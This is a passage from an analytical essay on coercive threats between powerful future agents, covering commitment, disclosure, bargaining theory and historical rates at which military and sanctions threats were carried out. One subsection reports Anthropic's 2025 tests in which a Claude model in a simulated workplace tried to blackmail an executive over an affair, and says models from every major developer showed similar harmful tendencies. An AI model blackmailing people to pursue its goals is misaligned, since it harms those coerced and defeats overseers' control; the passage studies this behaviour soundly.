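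Clifton gives three reasons why this might not be enough. Early on, a system that stops to make itself more transparent could fall behind its rivals. Systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they learn to inspect each other or redesign themselves. And very complex agents might never be able to disclose what matters. Inspecting a civilisation may not be practical if the only way to learn how willing it is to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

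Clifton also adds a cause that Fearon left out, which is that agents may make incompatible commitments. Fearon assumes that agents will settle on a peaceful outcome if there is a stable one that both prefer. But suppose Alice binds herself to punish any refusal while Bob, not knowing this, binds himself never to pay. Alice then carries out her threat and the animals suffer, even though each agent may have made a sensible guess about the other. Better commitment methods do not remove this danger, and may tempt agents to commit first. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance to bargain again if their first commitments turn out to be incompatible.

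Becoming somewhat better at making commitments could even do harm, because threateners whose threats are more believable may make more of them. Clifton says that internal game-theoretic modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this, but outsiders cannot check it. He also warns that competition might favour spiteful agents, for instance if developers select AI systems for outperforming their opponents rather than for doing well. A spiteful agent loses less by causing harm. If Alice enjoyed hurting Bob enough to gain 20 overall from carrying out her threat, *c* in the model would be −20. She would demand 60, and 60% of victims would refuse.

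Disclosure could still do a lot to prevent executed threats if Alice commits in advance to how she will use it. Suppose victims in the model can prove how much they would lose from the harm. Alice binds herself to demand 45% of whatever amount a victim proves, and to demand 45 from anyone who proves nothing. A victim who would lose 30 now pays 13.5 instead of refusing to pay 45 and suffering the harm. One who would lose 60 pays 27 instead of 45. Nobody loses by disclosing, so Alice carries out no threats, and her average gain rises from 20.25 to 22.5. This depends on her keeping to the formula. If she could change her demand after seeing the proof, she would ask the second victim for nearly 60, and he would have done better to prove nothing.

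DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents who can make disclosure conditional. In their example, two countries are on the verge of war over territory. The first country does not know whether the second has a strong army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the wrong place, so it will not attack on a guess. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong opponent would reject, and war follows if the army is strong. The second country could avoid this war by letting inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover where its weak point is.

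The second country can solve this by disclosing everything only if the first has bound itself not to exploit what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when agents can make such conditional commitments, any outcome they can achieve together can be an equilibrium, so long as each agent expects to do at least as well as it could while the others were trying to punish it. In an equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. The possible equilibria include wasteless outcomes, in which nobody carries out a threat.

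The result guarantees Bob only what he could secure if Alice did everything she could to hurt him, so an outcome in which he hands over almost everything to avoid the harm can also be an equilibrium. The possibility of punishment sustains these equilibria. There may be several peaceful equilibria, some better for Alice and others better for Bob, and the two would still have to settle on the same one.

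DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how computer programs could implement such commitments. Each program runs the others to see whether they would disclose and cooperate, and if they would, it does too. Because programs that run each other could loop forever, each has a small probability of cooperating without checking, which lets a rival exploit it slightly. The agents would need to be far more transparent, and far better at making conditional commitments, than human institutions or AI systems were in 2023. Systems from different developers might not understand each other's commitments. An agent that shows a rival its code could also reveal the information it wanted to protect, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything forbidden.

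A footnote in Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* points out that a threatener who perfectly foresaw the victim's answer would never make a threat that had to be carried out. But one reader replied that a threatener could choose not to predict the victim's answer. Alice might commit herself to threatening Bob whatever he has resolved to do, and make this believable by never reading his code. Bob could likewise resolve not to give in without checking what she has committed herself to. If both do so, their ability to predict each other does not protect the animals.

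### Is it rational to follow through?

A machine leaves Alice no further choice, but many threateners have to decide again after a refusal, and philosophers disagree about what a rational agent would then do. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, gives the example of Abigail, who wants a job that Burt may also apply for. She threatens that if he applies, she will tell his wife he is having an affair. The affair is with Abigail herself. If Burt applies anyway, telling his wife would reveal a secret Abigail would rather keep and would gain her nothing.

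On the standard view, a rational agent chooses whichever act has the best expected consequences from that point on, so Abigail should keep quiet. She could have hired someone in advance to tell Burt's wife, but Finkelstein sets such devices aside, comparing them to a pill that makes people act in a certain way. Swallowing the pill may be rational, but that doesn't make the later behaviour rational. Finkelstein also rules out bluffing, arguing that if it were rational, Burt would know this and no threat would be believable. This argument is weaker, since an agent who bluffed only some of the time might still be frightening.

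The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a way for agents to bind themselves without a device, starting with promises. Two farmers, Clarence and Doreen, each need help with ploughing, and both will retire after the harvest. If Doreen helps this week, Clarence will have nothing to gain by helping her next week, so she has no reason to trust him. Both would do better if he could sincerely promise to help. Gauthier argued that a rational agent chooses the best overall plan and follows it without weighing each act separately, unless circumstances change so that another plan would be better. On this view, Clarence should keep his promise.

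The same reasoning seems to imply that Abigail should carry out her threat, but her case differs from Clarence's in an important way. When Clarence has to keep his word, he has already had Doreen's help and is still glad he made the promise. Abigail has to carry out her threat only if it has failed, and by then she wishes she had never made it.

On Gauthier's early account, a threat is rational if the agent can expect beforehand that threatening, and following through when necessary, will have a better average result than doing something else. Alice's average gain in the model of private information is 20.25, so on this account she should follow through every time a victim refuses.

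Gauthier later tried to justify following through as part of a general policy of making and carrying out threats, which could be beneficial even when a particular threat failed. Joe Mintoff objected that the first threat might fail, leaving the policy with no benefits so far and no guarantee of any later, so a rational agent could not justify starting it. Gauthier accepted the objection. Finkelstein prefers his early account. She argues that the real difference is between plans with certain benefits and plans with risky ones, and that this doesn't separate promises from threats. Her argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that Clarence should stay at home once his field is ploughed.

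A parallel dispute concerns morality. Many critics of nuclear deterrence rely on what Finkelstein calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Gregory Kavka first stated it explicitly in 1978, although he thought that some deterrent threats were exceptions. Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn reasoned in the other direction, arguing that if one may threaten a wrongdoer, one may build a device that carries out the threat automatically, and that if one may build the device, one may carry out the threat by hand. Alexander acknowledged that his account would allow a town to set up an automatic machine gun to shoot people who walked on the courthouse lawn, as long as the town gave them enough warning.

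The dispute about rationality affects how easily agents can make believable threats. If Gauthier's early account is right, rational agents who can see how each other reason may not need machines or reputations to make their threats believable. On the standard view they do, and a rational Alice may build the machine knowing that it could one day carry out a threat she would no longer choose to carry out.

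## How often threats have been carried out

Nobody has measured how often agents with conflicting values and the resources of many star systems carry out their threats, because no such agents exist. The nearest comparisons are human. Political scientists have catalogued hundreds of threats between governments, which, like Alice and Bob, have no higher authority to enforce their deals. The comparison is imperfect because governments mostly threaten each other with attack or lost trade, which the target itself would suffer, whereas Alice threatens third parties because Bob cares about them.

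The execution rate of threats depends on how often victims refuse and how often threateners follow through after a refusal. If 80% of victims refuse and threateners carry out half of the refused threats, the execution rate is 40%. Many studies of threats report only how often they succeed, so they give some indication of how often victims refuse but don't measure how often threateners follow through.

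### Military threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) compiles 210 cases in which one or more states threatened another with force. Schelling distinguished compellent threats, which aim to make an opponent give something up or change its behaviour, from deterrent threats, which aim to stop an opponent from doing something. Alice's threat is compellent, since she wants Bob to hand over resources.

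Sechser counted a threat only if the challenger explicitly demanded a material change in the existing situation and promised military action if the target refused, either in words or through public manoeuvres. He left out threats made during wars and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He also left out demands that a state accept the loss of something the challenger had already seized, because the target could comply by doing nothing.

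He kept threats that may have been insincere, since targets often cannot tell at the time. Some challengers are bluffing. Others plan to attack whatever the target's answer, as some observers say the United States did with Iraq in 2003, or write demands that they hope the target will refuse, as Austria did with Serbia in 1914. If such a challenger attacks, the attack looks like an executed threat, although the challenger may have wanted war all along.

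Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4%. In the other 123 they complied partly or not at all. The dataset records whether the challenger used violent force at any point, but Sechser's article gives no total. A total would not exactly measure how often threats were carried out, because challengers sometimes use a little force early on to show that they are serious.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* applies a stricter test to the same data, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. By that test, a little over 30% of threats succeeded. The two tests give different results for the Soviet threat against Czechoslovakia in 1968, which in this report's terms was an executed threat that worked. Sechser's first article lists it as a success because the Czechoslovak government eventually complied, but *Standoffs*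 lists it as a failure because compliance came after minor fighting.

By the stricter figure, over 30% of targets gave in without any use of force, so challengers can have carried out at most about 70% of these threats. The true share could be far lower, because challengers may drop a threat when the target refuses, and some targets comply only in part.

Individual refusals have ended very differently. Cebul, who studies American coercion, writes that Slobodan Milošević ignored demands to withdraw Serbian troops from Kosovo in 1999 and NATO bombed Serbia. Saddam Hussein rejected American demands in 1990–91 and again in 2002–3, and a war followed each time. Iran, by contrast, refused in 1979 to release the hostages it held at the American embassy. By the time it freed them in 1981, according to Sechser, the American threat to use force had dissipated.

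### Which military threats succeed

Visible preparation seems to make threats much more likely to succeed. When challengers mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres after making a threat, 81 of 162 threats succeeded. Without these displays, only 6 of 48 did. We would expect this if victims give in mainly when they believe the threatener. But this is only a correlation, and challengers may prepare more visibly when they already think a threat will work.

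Challengers that spent more on their militaries than their targets did got full compliance less often (36.2% of the time) than challengers that spent less (59.6%). Nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases against states without nuclear weapons. Sechser suggests that targets worry more about their reputation when the challenger is powerful, because giving in once may invite the same challenger to make further demands.

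Another possible reason, from the model of private information, is that threateners who would lose little by following through demand more and so are refused more often. These figures do not test the model, however, because military spending is a poor measure of how much an attacker would lose by attacking.

Nuclear weapons cause enormous harm, but Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that using them for coercion would usually hurt the challenger too much for the threat to be believable. A state that destroyed a city to win a border dispute could expect sanctions and isolation, and might ruin the land it wanted. They find that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time by their stricter test, compared with 32% for other challengers. The gap was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for other differences between the cases, so the safer conclusion is that nuclear weapons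 made little difference. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30% and think that a large advantage in destructive power can help.

Deterrent threats appear to work somewhat more often. Sechser cites one study in which threats to protect another state succeeded about 59% of the time, and another, limited to great powers, in which they succeeded 50% of the time. He warns that the comparison is tentative because states choose when to make each kind of threat. It is also hard to know whether a deterrent threat worked, since the opponent may never have intended to attack.

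### Threats of economic sanctions

The record on sanctions is fuller. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a dataset, usually known as TIES, of 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions on another to change its policies. The sanctions range from tariffs and aid cuts to asset freezes and blockades. A threat could be an official's statement, a draft law, or a law that would impose sanctions if the target continued some behaviour. It did not have to be specific, as long as it raised the possibility of sanctions and identified the offending behaviour.

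States imposed sanctions in 845 of the cases (60%) and only threatened them in 567 (40%). Some of the 845 have no recorded threat, so 60% is not the share of threats that were carried out.

*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) comes closer to measuring how often threats are carried out. It examines 625 cases that include a threat and have complete data on the points it studies. The target gave in, fully or partly, in 134 of them (21.4%). The sender imposed sanctions in 285 of the other 491 (58%), so the threat was carried out in 45.6% of all 625 cases.

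In the remaining 206 cases (33%), the target did not give in and the sender did not impose sanctions. We cannot treat all of these as bluffs or changes of heart, because some ended in a negotiated settlement that may have given the sender much of what it wanted.

The 45.6% is close to the 45% in the main example of the model of private information only by coincidence. In that example, Alice was bound to carry out every threat that was refused. Targets of sanctions refused about 79% of the time, much more often than Alice's victims, but senders carried out little more than half of the refused threats.

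| Record | Period | Cases | Target gave in | Dropped or settled | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military threats (Sechser) | 1918–2001 | 210 | 41.4%, in full | No total given | No total given |
| Military threats, stricter test (Sechser and Fuhrmann) | 1918–2001 | 210 | Over 30%, in full and without force | No total given | At most about 70% |
| Threats of sanctions (Morgan and Kobayashi) | 1945–2005 | 625 | 21.4%, fully or partly | 33.0% | 45.6% |
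| All sanctions cases, including some with no recorded threat (Morgan and colleagues) | 1945–2005 | 1,412 | Not comparable | 40% threatened only | 60% imposed |

Unlike the harm Alice threatens, the harm from sanctions can be stopped. Of the 285 targets that came under sanctions after refusing, 93 later gave in fully or partly. A sender may therefore impose sanctions to continue bargaining, with a reasonable hope of getting its way, whereas Alice gains nothing from Bob by hurting the animals once he has refused for good. Her position would be more like the sender's if she could hurt them a little each day until he gave in.

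Many sanctions also bear little resemblance to extortion. Nearly half the TIES cases concern only trade disputes, and a tariff can please domestic producers even if it fails to change the foreign government's behavior. We should expect a sender that benefits from the harm itself to follow through more readily than one that doesn't.

### Do senders and targets behave strategically?

If governments reached these outcomes through the sort of reasoning described in earlier sections, we might have some basis for predicting what other strategic agents would do. Morgan and Kobayashi tested whether governments reasoned this way, using a model that Morgan had developed with Anne Miers in 1999.

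In the model, a target is either weak and would comply once sanctions began, or tough and would endure them. The sender does not know which kind it faces. It would like to sanction only weak targets, because sanctions against a tough target harm the sender and achieve nothing.

A weak target is therefore tempted to hold out and hope that the sender mistakes it for a tough one. Every weak target would do this if senders always backed down. If senders always imposed sanctions, only tough targets would hold out, and sanctions would be pointless. In equilibrium, some weak targets hold out, and the sender imposes sanctions just often enough that a weak target does equally well by holding out or giving in.

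Suppose the disputed policy is worth 10 to a weak target, and the target would lose 10 from a short period of sanctions. The sender then needs to impose sanctions half the time. If the target would lose 40 instead, one time in five is enough, because a weak target that holds out has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40, which cancel out. The model therefore implies that senders should carry out harsher threats less often, for the same reason that Alice needs to be less convincing when the harm is greater.

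Contrary to the model's prediction, Morgan and Kobayashi found that after a refusal, senders were more likely to impose sanctions when the expected cost to the target was major or severe than when it was minor. The result was statistically weak but became stronger when they controlled for trade ties, alliances and types of government. The model also predicts that targets will give in more often when the issue matters more to the sender, but threats over security issues, which the study assumes matter most to senders, succeeded less often. The main analysis clearly supported only one of the six predictions. Threats succeeded more often when sanctions would be cheap for the sender, but that result lost statistical significance once they included other factors.

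Their measures are crude, because coders judged the likely costs from newspapers and history books, and because a security issue may matter just as much to the target as to the sender. Still, the results held up in several versions of the analysis. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets seem to take very little notice of each other, at least in the way the theory expects, and suggest that researchers look more at legal enforcement and at how firms adjust.

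Legal enforcement could create a commitment that nobody designed for a particular opponent. Morgan and colleagues describe laws that require officials to review every year whether countries are spreading nuclear weapons, trafficking drugs or sponsoring terrorism, and that impose sanctions on those that are. Such a law is a little like Alice's machine, in that it may punish a target that was never going to yield, because officials are applying a rule rather than weighing that target's resolve.

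The finding about harsh sanctions also affects how we should interpret the 45.6%, which counts a minor import restriction and a total embargo equally. If senders follow through more often on the harsher threats that targets refuse, the share of threatened harm that happens could be higher than the share of threats carried out. In the model of private information, the share of harm was lower because the victims who refused were those who minded the harm least.

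A sender may also carry out a threat to influence later targets. In *Sending a Message*, Peterson argues that governments facing an American sanctions threat look at how the United States treated earlier targets that resisted. If the United States recently backed down, they conclude that it tends to make empty threats and are less likely to give in.

### What the records leave out

All these percentages depend on which threats researchers can find. The most successful threats may leave no trace, because newspapers have little to report when a victim gives in quickly and quietly. Sechser criticizes two older datasets on international crises for including only disputes that led to military action or raised the chance of it, which means they can miss threats that worked at once and threats that everybody ignored. His own dataset was meant to correct this, but more than 90% of its cases appear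 in public news sources of the time, and private threats between diplomats would be hard for anyone to count.

Some threats work without being stated. Most states do not invade their neighbours, perhaps partly because they expect retaliation. Through its laws, the United States in a sense threatens every country with sanctions for sponsoring terrorists or exploding a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues leave out countries that never break such laws, since counting them all would vastly overstate how well threats work. This is sensible, but it means that the execution rate depends partly on which threats researchers count.

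Leaving out threats that succeeded in private makes execution look more common than it is. If 625 such threats of sanctions were added to the original 625 cases, the execution rate would fall from 45.6% to about 23%. Leaving out private threats that were carried out has the opposite effect. Morgan and Kobayashi exclude sanctions with no recorded threat, although they think senders had likely made threats behind the scenes. If 200 of those sanctions had followed a private threat, adding only them to the original 625 cases would raise the rate to about 59%. Both additions are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real numbers, but neither is absurdly large for a dataset of 1,412 cases.

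Researchers never see the threats that agents considered but didn't make. A government that expects a firm refusal, and would not want to follow through, will usually not make the threat. The recorded cases are therefore mostly those in which somebody thought a threat was worth trying. If threats became easier to make or more credible, agents might start making the ones they now reject, and the old success rate would be a poor guide to how those would turn out.

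This kind of selection can even make the most believable threats fail most often. Fearon (2002) argues this for threats that a defender makes after a rival has already challenged it. If the rival could see from the start that the defender was likely to fight, it would have challenged the defender only if it was unusually determined. In the crises we observe, the defender's most believable threats are therefore aimed at the opponents least likely to back down. The defender's evident resolve may still have prevented many other crises, none of which appears in the sample.

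Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether something similar explained the poor record of nuclear-armed challengers, which might have made their threats in harder disputes. They found little sign of it. About 51% of the demands by nuclear-armed challengers concerned territory or leadership, which states usually care about most, compared with 72% of the demands by others. Their conclusion also barely changed when they used a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat succeeds. These checks help, but no statistical model can fully account for the threats that states chose not to make.

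Studies of famous cases find that coercion succeeds less often. Cebul cites Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, who examined 15 prominent attempts at coercion by the United States and found no complete successes. The choice of cases also skewed early research on sanctions. According to Morgan and colleagues, that research concentrated on cases that were prominent because they had dragged on for years without success, and so concluded that sanctions do not work. Of the TIES cases with a known outcome, 56% ended with the target giving in at least partly or with a negotiated settlement, and 45% of those successes came before any sanctions began.

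Some datasets of threats include wars that no threat preceded. Sechser criticises an earlier dataset for treating every war between states as a failed compellent threat. It lists Egypt and Syria as having made a failed threat in 1973, although they made no demand before their surprise attack on Israel. Using that dataset to estimate how often threats are carried out would count attacks as executed threats even when the target had been offered no way to avoid them.

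The results also depend on what counts as one case. TIES counts each target separately, so it records 71 cases from a single campaign between 2000 and 2005, in which the United States threatened countries that had joined the International Criminal Court to make them exempt Americans from prosecution. Sechser counts a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 as one case, because Japan backed them all with one threat. Neither choice is wrong, but when each target counts separately, an agent that sent the same threat to a thousand victims could dominate the average.

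Outside international politics, people often quote figures that sound like execution rates but measure something else. The share of wage negotiations that end in a strike counts negotiations in which the union never threatened to strike, and it doesn't measure how many threats unions dropped. The share of victims who pay after a ransomware attack is also a poor substitute. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so part of the harm comes before any refusal. A victim who refuses may restore the files from a backup, and the criminals may or may not carry out a further threat to publish them. Kidnappers have also done serious harm before they ask for a ransom, and we can't infer what happened to the hostage from a family's refusal to pay.

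### Threats by language models

Experiments with AI systems can avoid some of these gaps, because researchers can record every message. In tests published in 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave models goals and access to information in simulated workplaces. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people react to descriptions of AI, reprints part of Anthropic's account. In one test, Claude discovered an executive's affair and tried to blackmail him by threatening to tell his wife and superiors.

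Anthropic reported that models from every major developer it tested showed at least some willingness to cause the kinds of harm a disloyal employee might, when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. It called this behaviour agentic misalignment and said it knew of no instances in real use at the time.

The blackmail test is evidence that a language model can find a person's weak point and use it without being told to. It is not evidence of how often models carry out threats, because Anthropic describes Claude making the threat but does not describe the executive refusing and Claude then exposing him. To measure an execution rate, an experimenter would need to have the executive refuse many times and let the model decide what to do next. A model that had learned from human writing how blackmailers talk might make a threat fluently without any settled disposition to carry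 it out. It might also follow through at once, even when doing so could no longer help it. A count of blackmail messages cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which have very different implications for Bob.

### What carries over

Governments carried out nearly half of the recorded threats in the 625 sanctions cases, and more than half of those that targets refused. Even if many successful threats went unrecorded, governments still carried out hundreds. This rules out the idea that agents with a lot to lose and plenty of time to negotiate will almost always settle before anyone carries out a threat. The published totals for military threats are not enough to tell whether such threats are commonly carried out or only in a minority of cases. The dropped and settled cases are encouraging because they show that a refusal often does not end in the threatened harm.

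We can't infer a probability for the far future from any of these figures. Many sanctions threats went unexecuted because the sender backed down after the target refused, and Alice's machine would remove that option. If future threateners could bind themselves completely and victims refused as often as the targets of sanctions did, the execution rate would be 79% instead of 46%. But victims who knew that every threat was real would presumably refuse less often, and threateners who expected refusals might make fewer threats. We can't estimate the size of these changes from the human record.

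## Whether threats grow with the resources agents control

Even a reliable execution rate would not be enough to estimate the harm from threats, because it counts small and enormous threats equally. Future agents may have far more to threaten with. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that once AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society develops will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. If such a civilisation used the same share of its resources for threats as a poorer one, the harm would grow in proportion to its wealth. Threats could become one of its main activities if that share rose, and might become a minor problem if it fell.

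Threats take up resources in several ways. Alice may spend resources on hurting the animals, or on being able to hurt them, and Bob may give her resources so that she doesn't hurt them. These amounts can grow at different rates.

### If threats keep pace with wealth

Suppose Bob has linear values and controls *R* units of resources, and Alice demands a fraction *f* of them. He will refuse unless the harm would cost him at least *fR*. If each unit of Alice's resources can cause *k* units of harm, as Bob measures it, she needs

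*fR*/*k*

units to carry out the threat. Here *k* is simply her leverage.

Suppose Bob controls 1,000 units of resources (*R*), Alice demands 10% of them (*f*), and *k* is 10. She demands 100 units and needs 10 to carry out the threat, or 1% of Bob's resources. If his resources grow to 1 billion, she demands 100 million and still needs 1%, now 10 million, but the harm she threatens is a million times larger. She spends the 10 million only if he refuses, so the average amount spent also depends on how often threats are carried out.

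The model is only an illustration. It gives a constant share because it assumes that *f* and *k* stay the same as *R* grows, and nobody knows whether they would.

Leverage could well rise. Anthis thinks threats are especially worrying if it is easy to create artificial beings that can suffer, which would reduce the resources needed to cause harm. If *k* rose from 10 to 100, Alice would need only 1 unit to threaten the original Bob, or 0.1% of his resources. But Bob would still refuse to hand over 100 units unless he expected to lose at least 100 otherwise. Higher leverage therefore reduces the resources Alice needs, but not the minimum harm she has to threaten. A civilisation could use a shrinking share of its resources to execute threats while the suffering they caused grew as fast as its wealth.

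Alice may also threaten more than the minimum harm, for instance because Bob suspects that she is bluffing. She can easily do this when causing harm takes few resources. With *k* at 100, the 10 units she used to need would cause a harm of 1,000, which is as bad for Bob as losing everything he owns.

### Bargaining with variable threats

Bargaining theory gives a reason to think agents might spend a rising share of their resources on the ability to do harm. The deal two agents reach depends partly on what would happen if they failed to agree, so each can gain by making that outcome worse for the other.

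Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations involving threats. In his solution, as Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) describe it in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, each agent first declares what it will do if negotiations break down. The agents then work together to get the best total result they can, and divide the amount by which it exceeds what they would have had after a breakdown.

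The arithmetic is simple when agents can pay each other. Suppose Alice and Bob can produce a total of *S* by cooperating, and a breakdown would leave them with *d*₁ and *d*₂. By agreeing, they gain *S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂ between them. Each gets its breakdown payoff plus half of this gain, so Alice receives

*d*₁ + (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

If *S* is 100 and a breakdown would leave both with nothing, each receives 50. Now suppose Alice threatens to hurt the animals if the talks fail, which would leave her with −5 and Bob with −45. They would gain 150 in total by agreeing, so each gets 75 more than a breakdown would leave them. Alice receives 70 and Bob receives 30, so she gains 20 from the threat without carrying it out.

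Alice's settlement improves by half a unit for each unit that a breakdown would take from Bob, and worsens by half a unit for each unit that it would take from her. A threat therefore helps her only if her leverage is above 1. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which one player could make the other lose 2 by giving up 3 itself. Nash's solution gives this player nothing extra, but an alternative that goes back to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley ignores the threatener's own losses and would reward the player.

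The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by Diffractor, points out that if everyone expects to divide gains in this way, agents have a reason to invent nastier and nastier harms, not "to actually be used, mind you", but to improve their bargaining position. An agent that finds a new way to hurt an opponent, which the opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it.

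The formula sets no limit on how much Alice can gain by threatening greater harm. If she could leave Bob with −245 instead of −45, she would receive 170, which is the whole 100 they produce together plus another 70 from Bob's other resources. As long as Bob has something left to hand over, each further unit of harm she can threaten brings her half a unit, so she should keep adding to her capacity for harm whenever another unit takes less than half a unit of her resources.

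Bob can do the same. Suppose he could make a threat just like Alice's, which would cost him 5 and her 45. If the talks failed and both carried out their threats, each would end up with −50. Neither would have an advantage, and they would go back to receiving 50 each. But if each had to spend 10 beforehand to make its threat possible, the two would be worse off than if neither had bothered:

| Who builds the capacity to harm | Alice's result | Bob's result |
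|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Alice only | 60 | 30 |
| Bob only | 30 | 60 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

Alice does better by building weapons no matter what Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. So they spend a fifth of what they produce on weapons they don't use.

That fifth would not change if the stakes, the harms and the building costs all grew by the same factor. It would rise if richer agents also discovered new kinds of harm. In this example, a new weapon is worth building if it costs less than half the advantage it would give over an unarmed opponent, even if the opponent will build one too.

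### How far to trust the model

Nash's solution assumes that agents will carry out their declared threats if negotiations fail, which is hard to guarantee in a single encounter. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue for a firmer foundation and apply similar reasoning to agents who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, where they find enforcement much less of a problem. Even so, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) note in the published version of their paper that economists have rarely applied the theory's version for more than two agents. The theory is better evidence of what agents have a motive to do than of what they will do.

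Diffractor objects to the solution itself. In the example, Alice would not want to hurt the animals if the talks failed, because doing so would leave her 5 worse off. She makes the threat only because she expects Bob to give in. Diffractor suggests counting only fallback plans that each agent would still want to follow if the other followed its own. Alice's fallback would then be to do nothing, and she and Bob would receive 50 each.

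Diffractor doesn't claim to have solved the problem. There may be many such fallback plans, some better for Alice and others better for Bob, and it is unclear how to extend the idea to larger groups. One reader also objected that agents would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. If Alice made herself enjoy hurting animals, cruelty would become a fallback she sincerely wanted, so it would count under the new rule.

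Both agents in Nash's solution know everything that matters, so neither carries out a threat. Real agents would have the same motive to build the capacity to carry out threats but would know less about each other. If Alice built it only to improve her share and then misjudged what Bob would accept, she might have to use it.

### What victims lose by paying

Extortion could also take a large share of resources without any executed threats. If Bob gives up a tenth of his remaining resources each time someone threatens him, he has 35% left after ten threats and less than 10% after twenty-two. Many moderate demands could therefore take most of what morally better agents own, as Moorhouse and MacAskill worry, even if no single threatener demands an enormous amount. Bob could lose this much even if he was right to accept each demand considered separately.

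These payments also strengthen the threateners. In the model where Alice demands 100 and needs 10 to execute her threat, one payment gives her enough to carry out ten threats against other victims. If Bob never makes threats, he has no similar source of income. Over time, a growing share of the civilisation's resources could pass to agents willing to use threats.

Whether the world becomes worse depends on what those agents do with the money. Alice wastes it from Bob's point of view, but unlike resources spent on hurting animals, the money still pays for something somebody wants. If Alice's values are better than Bob's, extortion might even improve the world.

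### More agents and more possible threats

A civilisation spread across many star systems might contain many independent powers. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

Suppose several equal powers share a fixed amount of resources, and each prepares to extort a tenth of what every other power owns. With a leverage of 10, each power needs 1% of its own resources per rival.

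| Number of powers | Possible pairs | Share of all resources needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 45 | 9% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99% |

The table counts opportunities for threats. Its last row would be absurd as a forecast, because every power would have to threaten all the others at once, including those that shared its values, and threats of equal strength would mostly cancel out. The table also shows that wealth and the number of agents have separate effects. If ten existing powers become richer, there are still 45 pairs, but if each newly settled star system becomes independent, the opportunities for threats multiply.

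Alice can also use the same harm to threaten many agents at once. If fifty agents would each give up 10 to save the same animals, she could collect up to 500 while threatening no more animals than she would need to threaten a single agent. But each agent may hope that the others will give in. If too many hold out, Alice carries out the threat, even though as a group they would rather have met her demand.

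Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's approach to larger groups. They have everyday obstruction in mind, such as a small lender who holds up a debt restructuring or a city employee who makes building permits expensive. In one example, many people can each produce one unit of output, but only if a regulator approves. Kohlberg and Neyman estimate that the regulator's position is worth about 25% of everything the group could produce.

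The estimate comes from considering every way the group could split into two opposing camps. The regulator approves if it is in the larger camp, which then gets more than the smaller one. If it is in the smaller camp, it refuses and nobody gets anything. The regulator's camp therefore never gets less than the other. Averaged over camps of every size, this advantage is a quarter of the total output.

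With several regulators, the result depends on whether one refusal is enough to stop production. Kohlberg and Neyman's formulas give these combined shares for the regulators when the rest of the group is very large:

| Number of regulators | One refusal stops production | Production stops only if all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 42% | 8% |
| 3 | 53% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | Under 0.01% |

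When any regulator can stop production, each additional regulator raises the total that producers have to pay. When production needs only one regulator's approval, regulators compete and none can charge much. Threats to create suffering look more like the case where any regulator can stop production, because an agent with enough computing power could carry one out without anyone else's help. They could be worse, since regulators can only reduce output to zero, while a threatener can create harms far larger than the value of any production it could block.

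Kohlberg and Neyman also include the cost of obstruction, such as the risk of a fine or prison. If refusing costs a single regulator a fraction *c* of the output destroyed, the regulator's share falls from 25% to 25% × (1 − *c*)². The share is about 6% if the cost is half the damage, and about 20% if it is a tenth of the damage (a leverage of about 10). Raising leverage from 10 to 100 would add only another 4 percentage points, so in this example reducing the cost of harm has a diminishing effect.

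### Why the share might fall

Some victims have values that limit how much a threatener can demand. Suppose no amount of cruelty could be worse for Bob than losing 500 units of resources. With a leverage of 10, Alice never needs more than 50 units to threaten him. That is 5% of his resources if he owns 1,000, but only 0.005% if he owns 1 million.

This calculation assumes that each unit of resources remains equally valuable to Bob as he grows richer. If his view also limits how good things can get, he may eventually have nearly everything he wants. He might then give up most of a vast fortune to prevent a modest harm. Alice would need to threaten less suffering, but she could extort a larger share of his resources. Bob would mind the loss less than its size suggests, since he had little use for the money, but Alice would be much richer.

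Threateners may also run out of things they want, and someone who can already satisfy every desire has little reason to extort more. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that self-interested desires usually fade faster than altruistic ones as people become richer, so even a weak desire to do good could eventually guide most of a very rich person's spending.

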